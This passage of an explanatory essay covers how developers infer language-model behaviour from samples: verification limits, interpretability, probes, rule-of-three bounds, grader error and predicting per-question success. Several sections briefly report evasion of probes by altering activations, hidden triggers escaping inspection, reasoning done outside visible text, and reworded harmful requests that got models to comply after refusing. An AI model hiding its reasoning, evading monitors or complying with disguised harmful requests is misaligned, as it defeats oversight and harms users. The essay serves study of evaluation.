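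Verification tools sometimes use sampling too. According to Kaulen and colleagues, one tool in the contest, NNV, first tests a fixed number of sample inputs to look for a counterexample. For larger networks, it also offers a method that scales better but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

### Properties without a definition

A faster verifier would still need a precise statement to prove. "The label stays the same" is a condition on output numbers, but there is no such condition for "harmful" or "honest". Even a narrow rule can be hard to write down. A developer could try to prove that a model never prints a certain password, but the model might still reveal it by spelling it backwards, writing it in another alphabet or giving hints that let the user guess it.

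One solution is to use a second network to define the property. In an example from the verification contest, one network generates pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance and another estimates the distance from the picture. The task is to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The proof covers both networks, but if the second network's estimates are inaccurate, the pictures can show the vehicle at the wrong distance even though the proof is correct.

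The same approach for language would use a grader model to define harm, and graders disagree. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three graders using Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Average agreement was 0.83 on attempts to get round a model's safeguards, but 0.44 on sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. On sycophancy, two of the graders agreed with each other at 0.80, but the third agreed with them at only 0.24 and 0.28. A proof that used one of these graders to define sycophancy could fail if another were used instead.

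Sampling has the same weakness, since a tester also needs a grader to count the bad answers. But a tester can look at the disputed answers and revise the count, whereas verification can't start until the definition is complete.

### What interpretability can say about untested inputs

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a network produces its answers. If they understand a mechanism, they can predict how the network will behave on inputs they haven't tried. For example, someone who knew how a model's attention heads copy a repeated list of digits could predict that the model would also continue a repeated string of nonsense. They would still have to run the model to check, because another part of the network might interfere.

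Researchers have explained only a small part of what large models do. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. The features left out so much that using them in place of the original activations damaged the model's performance about as much as a tenfold cut in training compute. The review suggests that a complete description of a leading model could need billions or trillions of features.

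Anthropic's attribution graphs show which features influenced one another while a model was answering a prompt. They gave satisfying insights for about a quarter of the prompts researchers tried. Each graph also describes only one prompt, so researchers have to generalise from a sample of prompts to draw conclusions about the model as a whole. A deliberately hidden mechanism could be even harder to find, and researchers have proved that in some kinds of network a hidden trigger can escape any practical inspection.

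Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems, with progress measured by empirical results. Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. It used to aim mainly at fully understanding how networks work, and now prioritises research that could help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

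Lindsey thinks interpretability has become more necessary. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more of what led to an answer. The team is working on ways to monitor activations and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour, including cases where AI systems attacked real people's computers. This work could reveal things that sampling outputs would miss, but it doesn't give developers a list of the inputs that will cause trouble. Monitoring shows what is happening on the input a model is currently processing, and an investigation starts after something has gone wrong.

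### Probes and the behaviour they predict

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something about the input or the answer. Probes need little compute, and once researchers have trained one on labelled examples, they can apply it to a new input before the model starts writing. Researchers can also use activations to estimate how often a rare behaviour would occur.

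In November 2026, Li and colleagues published an audit of what probes for unsafe behaviour measure. They studied four families of openly available models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. In one example, a user asked for a graphic description of domestic violence and the model refused. A probe trained to detect harmful requests gave a score of 0.998, while one trained to predict unsafe responses gave 0.069. Both scores were correct, but a developer who saw only the first might have expected a harmful answer.

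The audit measured accuracy by how often a probe gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes reached 0.98 at detecting harmful requests, compared with 0.90 for the combined scores of three grader models, but they beat the best single grader by only about 0.02. The probes reached only 0.83 at identifying unsafe responses, and the graders reached 0.84. A high score for detecting harmful requests is therefore poor evidence that a probe can predict what the model will do.

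However, probes trained directly on responses did much better. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the prompt alone whether the response would be unsafe, and tested it on requests outside its training data. It scored 0.983 on a Llama model and between 0.889 and 0.938 on the other three model families. On the Llama model it still scored 0.973 when all the requests were harmful, so it was not just recognising dangerous topics. This is the best evidence in the audit against the word "only", because the probe predicted behaviour on new inputs without seeing the responses.

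The probe had learned to do this from a sample of responses labelled by grader models, and the researchers measured its accuracy on another such sample. They didn't test whether its predictions of behaviour held up on requests from a different source. A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. In a part of the audit where the model's persona changed, response length alone was enough to score 0.995 on the Llama model.

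Even an accurate probe can raise mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a probe catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and that 100 of 100,000 responses are unsafe. It will flag 90 unsafe responses and 4,995 safe ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be real. Someone who knows how a probe works may also be able to defeat it. Li and colleagues made small changes to the activations that almost completely reversed the rankings of their earlier probes in all ten cases they tried. This required direct access to the activations, which a person typing prompts doesn't have.

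### How far the claim holds

Developers learn how a large language model behaves mainly by testing it on samples of inputs. Other methods are possible in principle, and some already exist. Developers can prove things about the restrictions around a model, and they can use probes on inputs they haven't tested. But nobody can yet derive from a model's parameters how it will respond across the full range of things people might ask. For that, developers depend on samples, which they also use to check their probes and explanations.

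Some researchers expect theory to reduce that dependence. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that benchmarks are a poor guide to what models can do, partly because high-scoring models may rely on memorised cues in the questions. It proposes using automata theory instead. An automaton is a simple abstract machine that reads symbols one at a time and moves between states. For example, a machine with two states can tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. If researchers can prove which automata a given type of transformer can imitate, they will know some of its abilities and limits on every input without testing any.

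If a proof shows that no transformer of a certain design can do a task, then no model of that design can do it when used in the way the proof assumes. Letting the model write out intermediate steps or use a calculator could change the result. A proof that the design can do the task is less informative, because a particular model may not have learned to do it. Most questions about behaviour, such as whether a model will flatter its users, are about what it learned in training, which the design alone doesn't determine.

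Kendiukhov places more hope in studying how abilities form during training. In an encouraging study of 34 models, Olsson and colleagues found that in every model with more than one layer, the ability to learn from the prompt improved abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, at the same time as attention heads that copy earlier sequences appeared. Kendiukhov argues that if researchers could identify the loss at which more advanced abilities appear, developers would know when to expect them and could prepare tests and safeguards. They might also detect a mechanism for deception as it starts to form and adjust the training to prevent it.

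Kendiukhov acknowledges that the most detailed work of this kind has so far been on very small models. The review also describes experiments in which a network first learned to use examples in its prompt and then, with more training, replaced that method with memorised answers. An explanation that was correct halfway through training could therefore be wrong by the end. Developers also can't apply loss thresholds from one another's models to their own. Even with a reliable threshold, a developer would know only when a model is likely to gain an ability, and would still need to find out which inputs lead the model to use it.

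## What does a clean result on a sample of inputs prove?

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 prompts at random from D_test, runs the model once on each, and never sees the behaviour they were looking for, such as the model helping with a cyberattack. The tester can calculate how high the behaviour rate r would have to be to make this clean result unlikely. The rate may still be above zero, because a rare behaviour often doesn't appear in 1,000 answers.

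### The rule of three

If the prompts are independent, each answer is clean with probability 1 − r, and all n answers are clean with probability (1 − r)^n. For 1,000 prompts, that probability is 37% when r is 0.1%, 14% when r is 0.2% and 5% when r is 0.3%. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so the upper bound is the value of r that solves this equation:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r ≈ 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three.

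After 1,000 clean prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the model answers a million queries a day of the same kinds as the test prompts, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the tester would need 3 million clean prompts, as many as users send in three days. Getting a bound below 3/n from n clean prompts requires extra information or assumptions.

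The usual error bar doesn't help when a test finds no failures. For an observed failure rate p on n inputs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero when p is zero, however small n is. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against error bars of this type for any evaluation with fewer than a few hundred questions.

The bound's 95% confidence means that if r were above 0.3%, the test would have had less than a 5% chance of coming out clean. It doesn't mean that r has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

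Testers usually look for more than one behaviour. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which applies the rule to software that reads financial documents, explains that each bound must meet a stricter standard for all of them to hold at once. A tester checking for 20 behaviours can divide the 5% by 20, which roughly doubles each bound, from 3/n to 6/n. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops a related bound on the probability of the most common category that a sample missed.

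### Zero complications in medicine

Doctors faced this problem long before AI developers did. In 1983 James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to them in the article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* One of their examples concerns contrast agents, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) examines the same example again. The standard agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent had the reaction.

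By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old one. The absence of reactions in 167 patients was weak evidence of an improvement, because the old agent would also have caused no reactions in a group that size 78% of the time.

Surgeons needed the same reminder in the 1990s, when some were reporting no deaths or complications from endoscopic operations. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for any series of more than 30 patients. With fewer patients, the rule gives a bound that is a little too high. After ten clean cases it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

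The best estimate of a risk, however, can be well below its upper bound. Winkler and colleagues suppose doctors expected the new contrast agent to be about as risky as the old one, and were 95% sure its risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, their best estimate would be 0.022%, and they could be 95% sure the risk was below 0.11%. Most of this confidence comes from what they believed beforehand.

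Mistaking an upper bound on an error rate for the actual rate can have serious consequences. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The programme had never produced a false positive, so the rule of three gave an upper bound of 0.023% on the false-positive rate. Taking that bound as the actual rate implied a 1.8% chance that the baby had the disorder, which affected about one child in 250,000. Winkler and colleagues combined the data with expert opinion to get a best estimate of the false-positive rate, which was lower than the bound and raised the chance to 5.3%.

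*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several of these bounds in one calculation compounds their pessimism, so the result is more extreme than the stated 95%.

### Software that must almost never fail

Two 1993 papers applied similar reasoning to the software in aircraft and other safety-critical systems. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this standard would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. Testers would wait an average of about 1.1 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

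Testing is more practical when a system receives inputs rarely and testers can check each one quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would fall to 1.3 years. By the same logic, it is much easier to show by testing that an AI model will stay below a given number of failures a year if it makes only a few important decisions a year than if it is a chatbot with millions of users.

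Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found that if software has run for t hours without failing, and the observer knew nothing about its reliability beforehand, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next t hours. Similarly, if a language model answers 1,000 prompts without a failure, there is about an even chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000. A chatbot that receives a million queries a day would receive that many in less than a minute and a half.

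An observer with good prior evidence can be more optimistic, as the doctors were about the contrast agent. But Littlewood and Strigini show that to conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million hours, the observer must have more or less believed it already. The obvious source of such a belief is the record of earlier products, but nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. The same difficulty applies to language models. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's record on the Firefox flaws was a poor guide to what its successor would do.

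Fixing a fault also weakens the evidence from earlier clean results. A programmer who fixes one fault may introduce another, so Littlewood and Strigini argue that only a long run without failures after the fix can show that the program is at least as reliable as before. Similarly, training a model not to give a bad answer changes the parameters that produce all its other answers, so clean results from before the training are evidence about a different model.

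### Weighing a clean result against a single failure

A clean result can also be judged by how far it should shift someone's opinion. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the test result if the higher of two possible values of r is true, divided by its probability if the lower value is true. Multiplying the prior odds of the higher value by this ratio gives the new odds. Kaur works for APIsec, a security company, and acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and goes back to the 1983 article.

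A clean result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is only weak evidence that r is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. All 520 answers will be clean 77% of the time if r is 0.05%, and 59% of the time if r is 0.1%. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the higher one a 44% chance instead of 50%.

The same test is much more informative about common behaviours. If a behaviour's rate is either 1% or 0.5%, just 138 clean prompts halve the odds that it is 1%. If all 520 prompts are clean, someone who initially gave the 1% rate a 50% probability should lower that to about 7%.

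The table shows Kaur's calculation for four pairs of rates, starting each time from a 50% chance that the higher rate is true. It compares a clean result on 520 prompts with a result of exactly one harmful answer.

| Rates compared | Chance of the higher rate after a clean result | Chance of the higher rate after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 21% | 35% |
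| 0.1% and 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

The clean result moves the probability further from 50% than the failure does in the first two rows, but less far in the last two. With 520 prompts, both results move it equally far when the higher rate is about 0.13%. With a larger test, this happens at a lower rate.

In the first two rows, even the single failure counts in the model's favour. A model with a failure rate of 1% would fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one with a rate of 0.5% would fail two or three times, so one failure fits the lower rate better. These rows therefore don't show that a clean result can cancel out a failure. For rare behaviours, most tests come out clean whichever rate is true, and even one failure is a bad sign.

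These comparisons concern how often a behaviour occurs, not whether the model can produce a harmful answer at all. One reproducible failure is almost enough to show that it can.

The number of prompts needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and initially considers the two equally likely. Before the regulator approved the release, a clean result would have to cut the odds that the model has the higher, unsafe failure rate by a factor of 100. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 prompts if the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, but 92,097 if they are 0.01% and 0.005%. The eight public test sets in Kaur's study have between 250 and 2,100 prompts each, so some are large enough for the first case, but all are far too small for the second.

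A skilled attempt to make a model misbehave can provide stronger evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Kaur imagines an expert who adapts each attempt to the model's last answer and whose campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 prompts without misbehavior to shift the odds between a misbehavior rate of 0.1% and one of 0.05% by the same factor. But if the expert would succeed against a safe model 85% of the time instead of 10%, a failed campaign would cut the odds that the model is unsafe by only a third.

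The expert's attempts count as one trial, even if there are a hundred of them, because each depends on the one before. To find out how often such a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, testers have to try it on a model they know can produce the harmful output. Kaur says laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the success rate.

### When 1,000 prompts count for fewer

The calculations so far assume that every prompt is an independent draw, but testers often write a few dozen templates and produce many variants of each. A model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the next, so later variants add less information.

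Suppose a test has 50 templates with 20 variants each. The within-template correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results are for variants of the same template. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results for any two prompts, and 1 if they always agree. Survey statisticians use it to calculate a design effect, where m is the number of variants per template:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The effective sample size is then 1,000 / 10.5, or about 95, and the rule of three gives a bound of roughly 3%, ten times the original 0.3%.

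Kaur warns that this last step is only a rough guide, because the design effect measures how much clustering increases the error in an average, not how it changes the chance of seeing no failures. A beta-binomial distribution, in which each template has its own failure rate, is more exact. For this test, it gives a bound of about 1.7%, still more than five times the bound for independent prompts.

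A clean test also provides no estimate of the correlation ρ. With no failures to examine, the tester can't see whether failures cluster, so they have to take ρ from another test or another model, or assume a high value to be safe.

Clusters of this size occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, put 120 prompts to four models five times each. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for groups of related questions could triple the standard error on a real evaluation, the same effect as losing eight-ninths of the sample.

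Counting responses instead of prompts can cause similar confusion. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early chatbot, reported that 4 of 328 prompts had led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur calculates that the share of prompts with a harmful response was probably between 0.33% and 3.09%. The share of responses that were harmful matters more to users, but it can't be calculated, because the company collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number that were harmful.

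### When the grader misses failures

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so other doubts now mattered more, such as whether testers could trust the program that checked the answers. They also denied ever having set a fixed limit on what testing can establish, since the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect.

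For language models, the program that checks the answers is usually another model. If this grader recognises only 60% of failures, it flags an answer with probability 0.6r, so 1,000 answers without a flag show that 0.6r is below 0.3%. Dividing by 0.6 gives a bound on r of 0.5%. This is a special case of a standard formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

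flagged rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

Here s is the share of failures the grader catches, and f is the share of good answers it wrongly flags. Setting f to zero gives the most cautious bound.

Many graders are much worse than 60%. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four graders with human judgements on 596 answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. One grader was a classifier built for this task, and the other three were general-purpose language models. The last column of the table shows what 1,000 unflagged answers would establish with each grader.

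| Grader | Share of harmful answers caught | Upper bound on r |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 0.31% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 0.46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 5.1% |

With the worst grader, a clean result on 1,000 prompts is worth about as much as one on 60 prompts with a perfect grader.

A tester can choose a grader that flags more answers, but it will also raise more false alarms. The graders behind the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) judged 16.4% of hazardous responses safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, the best balance among the combinations its developers tried. Graders with these error rates would flag hundreds of answers even from a perfectly safe model. To establish that a result is clean, people have to read the flagged answers and dismiss the false alarms. They also need to check some of the answers that passed, because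 any missed failures will be among them.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring a grader's error rates on answers that people have also labelled. Those rates are uncertain too. If the grader caught 12 of 20 harmful examples, the best estimate of the share it catches is 60%, but the true share could plausibly be as low as 39%. That would raise the bound from 0.5% to nearly 0.8%.

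The labelled examples also have to resemble the answers in the test. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared several automated graders with reference labels on a set of Chinese safety questions, then repeated the comparison after transforming the questions as an attacker might to disguise a request. Disagreement with the labels rose in 45 of the 49 combinations of grader and subject. A grader checked only on plain requests may therefore miss more failures on disguised ones.

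### What the bound covers

Even with independent prompts and a perfect grader, 3/n limits only the behaviour's average rate over D_test. If users send a different mixture of prompts, it places no limit on how often they will see the behaviour.

A clean result also doesn't limit the chance of failure on any particular prompt. The same average failure rate can come from occasional failures on every prompt or from certain failure on a few, and a test that tries each sampled prompt once is equally likely to come out clean in either case. The difference matters because attackers don't choose prompts at random. If the failures are concentrated, an attacker who finds one of the bad prompts can keep using it.

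One clean answer is weak evidence even about the prompt that produced it, because by the same 5% standard it is compatible with an elicitation probability q(x) of up to 95%. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 answers to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, varying the random seed and how randomly the model chose tokens. For about 7.5% of prompts, a single answer would have given a different verdict from the majority of the 20.

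Twenty clean answers to the same prompt lower the upper bound on q(x) to 14%. Lowering it to 0.3% takes about 1,000 clean answers, all of which are evidence about only that prompt. With 1,000 clean answers, a tester can therefore show either that the average rate over many prompts is probably below 0.3% or that the rate on a single prompt is, but not both.

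## Do answers on tested inputs predict the answer to an untested one?

Users can't tell from a bound on a model's average failure rate whether the model will answer their next question correctly. Most guess from how it did on similar questions. This usually works with people, because someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add two four-digit numbers, but it is less reliable with language models.

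### How people generalise from a model's answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make these guesses. They showed survey participants a question and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then showed participants how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate for the first question. The questions came from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench, and the survey produced 18,972 examples.

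When the two questions were paired at random, most people didn't change their estimate. The changes people did make were consistent enough that BERT, a small language model, could partly predict them from the text of the questions. BERT's predictions also suggest that wrong answers change people's estimates more often than right ones do, with average predicted chances of 46% and 32%.

Some of these expectations were wrong. The largest Llama 2 model correctly tracked three football players as they swapped positions. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve a second, almost identical puzzle, but it failed. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly and then got a basic arithmetic problem wrong.

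A more capable model can therefore do worse in practice if its successes mislead people. In an example adapted from the paper, model A can do arithmetic and nothing else. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A's users soon learn to ask it only for arithmetic, so every answer they get is right. B's users see it solve multivariable problems, so they trust it with all three subjects. If they ask about each subject equally often, a third of B's answers are wrong.

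Vafa and colleagues found some evidence of this in eight models. They scored how well each model's answers matched people's expectations. GPT-4 scored best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst when errors counted so heavily that a user would rely on the model only if at least 99% sure of the answer. However, scores in the second comparison ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the researchers estimated people's expectations with BERT. The models are also several generations old, and users have since had time to learn from experience.

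### Errors on easy questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether a cautious user could safely trust a model with easy questions alone. They gave models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families addition problems, anagrams, geography and science questions, and practical tasks such as reformatting data. They rated each question's difficulty by how often people expected an average person to get it wrong.

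The models made more mistakes on questions that people considered harder, so people's sense of difficulty helped predict errors. But the models were rarely free of errors at any level of difficulty. Every LLaMA model got less than 60% of the easiest questions right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, although it was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty.

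The earliest models often gave no usable answer, so users could see the failure. Later models more often gave plausible wrong answers, and people asked to check answers often accepted the wrong ones. Checking worked well only for easy additions and many of the anagrams, where answers are easy to verify.

The 2024 study left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning methods, both of which are now common. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, the models answered almost every question correctly. Their errors were concentrated in questions that required reasoning about probabilities or involved scientific knowledge still changing at the time. Different families of models gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions. A user could learn to be careful with questions like these, but a multiple-choice test in one subject doesn't show that errors on easy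 questions have disappeared elsewhere.

A model that succeeds at a task once may fail even when given the same task again. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task. Several made no errors on the runs they completed but failed outright on at least one other. A tester who ran each model only once could have ranked some of these among the best.

### The same request in different words

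Zhou and colleagues also asked the models each question in 15 natural wordings. In their example, a model might fail at "Add 3913 and 92" but then succeed at "3913 + 92 =". Models trained to follow instructions were generally less sensitive to wording than models that were only pretrained, but they were still somewhat sensitive at all levels of difficulty. Some wordings that worked well on hard questions led to more errors on easy ones, so a user who chooses a wording because it solved a hard problem may get worse answers to easy ones.

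Wording can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, tested this on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They started with 97 harmful requests from a public benchmark called SORRY-Bench. A program then made changes such as these:

- replacing words with near-synonyms
- adding or removing adjectives and adverbs
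- switching between the first and third person
- paraphrasing the whole request
- replacing one social group with another

After filtering, 1,836 reworded requests remained. The program didn't use the models' answers to search for wordings that worked, so the study measured the effect of fairly ordinary variation, a much weaker test than a determined attack.

Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94 of the original requests and GPT-5.5 refused 93. Three automated graders, voting by majority, flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original but complied with a reworded version. Three researchers then checked whether each reworded version still had the same harmful intent and whether the answer complied with it. Of the 312 cases, 19 passed both checks. In 159 of the others, the reworded version no longer had the original intent.

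The two models answered about 3,400 rewordings of requests they had refused, and 19 of those answers, about 0.6%, were confirmed changes from refusing to complying. Someone who predicted that a model would also refuse the next rewording would almost always be right. But the 19 cases came from 11 of the 167 combinations of model and refused request that the researchers could test, so at least one rewording got the model to comply in 6.6% of combinations. The researchers tested about 20 rewordings per combination on average, and testing more could raise that share but not lower it.

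These figures could be too low or too high. The researchers read only the answers that the graders had flagged, so they may have missed some failures. But three of the 19 cases came from replacing one social group with another, which arguably changes the request. The reviewers' agreement on the flagged cases was also only moderate.

Moshood and colleagues then compared the results with Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards for the models. They found 56 safety claims, of which 29 could be tested with prompts. SORRY-Bench had a suitable prompt for only 17 of these. For nine of the 17, a switch from refusing to complying would count as evidence against the claim, and the confirmed cases contradicted six of those nine claims. For the other three, the researchers report only that they found no counterexample.

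### Rating what a question demands

People's guesses go wrong partly because two questions on the same subject can require different abilities. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) try to predict a model's success on each question from the abilities that question requires.

GPT-4o followed written instructions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, each running from 0 for no demand to 5 or above for very high demand. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. As a rule of thumb, a tenth as many people could answer with each step up a scale. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of human raters on a sample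 of the questions.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers take the questions on which no other demand is rated higher. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls as the demand rises. A simple version is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(s(d − a)))

Here d is the level of demand and s is the steepness of the curve. The model's ability, a, is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For an invented model with a = 4 and s = 1.5, the curve gives these values:

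| Level of demand (d) | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 | 95% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 18% |

This model would score about 89% on a test split equally between levels 2 and 3, and 34% on one split equally between levels 4 and 5. Someone who knew only the first score would badly overestimate the second, but could predict it if they knew the curve and the demands of the new questions.

The 2025 preprint of the same paper gives an example with a real model, Llama-3.1-405B. On questions that mainly required knowledge of natural science, it scored 62% and had an ability of 4.3. Repeating all the level 5 questions 500 times would have lowered its score to below 40% but left its ability at 4.3.

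The method also helps explain why people disagree about whether language models can reason. Zhou and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. Both benchmarks are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, but a typical GSM8K question has a quantitative demand of about 2, while OlymMATH Hard questions often have demands of 4 or 5.

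A curve like this shows averages, so the hypothetical model might always solve the same half of the level 4 questions and never solve the rest. A predictor has to use more than one scale to tell these questions apart.

### Predicting success on a single question

For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the model's success on a question. The forest used the question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They compared it with two predictors that used the question's text. One was a random forest that used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meanings of words. The other was a small Llama model fine-tuned for the same task.

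The table shows how well each predictor ranked the questions a model got right above those it got wrong. The measure is AUROC, which Li and colleagues also used for probes. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The figures are averages that give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Questions being predicted | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
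|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings ranked questions no better than the fine-tuned model. The ratings' advantage grew as the questions became less familiar, and on new benchmarks the word embeddings were no better than guessing. The average score people usually quote for a model always has an AUROC of 0.5, because it gives every question the same chance of success.

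The ratings also gave more accurate probabilities. If a predictor gives many questions a 70% chance of success, the model being tested should get about 70% of them right. On new tasks, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates was about 2 percentage points for the ratings and 7.5 for the fine-tuned model. The Effective Altruism Forum post *recent progress on the science of evaluations* notes that this improvement was much bigger than the one in AUROC.

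Microsoft, one of the organisations involved, reports in its summary, *ADeLe*, that the method is about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure is probably the AUROC on familiar tasks, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama, and not the share of predictions that were correct. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for Llama.

### Starting from a hundred questions

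Training a separate predictor for every new model takes a lot of test results. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, reduced the number by training one predictor on results from many earlier models. Its inputs were a description of the new question and a record of which of about 100 reference questions the model had got right. To use the predictor on a new model, a tester only has to run that model on the reference questions.

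They tested the predictor on two collections of questions, one with results from 30 models and the other with results from 14 OpenAI models. To make the test hard, they trained the predictor on some models and tested it on quite different ones. For the OpenAI collection, for example, they left every version of GPT-4 out of the training data.

When the new questions came from the same mix as the training questions, the shared predictor was nearly as good as predictors trained on thousands of the new model's own answers. Using more than about 100 reference questions added little, and choosing them at random worked about as well as more sophisticated methods. *Scales++* (2025) instead chooses small test sets using 16 of the demand scales.

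Predictors did worse on kinds of questions they hadn't been trained on, such as arithmetic after training on other types of reasoning. In some of these tests, even predictors trained on thousands of the model's own answers did poorly. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that language models may be inherently hard to predict. But they described questions with text embeddings, and the later results with demand ratings suggest that better descriptions would have helped.

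### Where the predictions weaken

Even with demand ratings, predictions of whether a model will answer correctly get worse on unfamiliar questions, especially for models that reason before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. An AUROC of 0.75 means that, given one question the model answers correctly and one it gets wrong, the predictor ranks them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

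Zhou and colleagues blame the weaker predictions on new benchmarks on gaps in the training questions. Some benchmarks contain combinations of demands that the others lack, and there were too few very hard questions to show where the strongest models fail. They expect a broader set of questions to make predictions on new benchmarks as good as those on familiar ones, but they haven't shown this. Current models are stronger than o1, which already got 84% of the questions right, so the set would now need many more hard questions.

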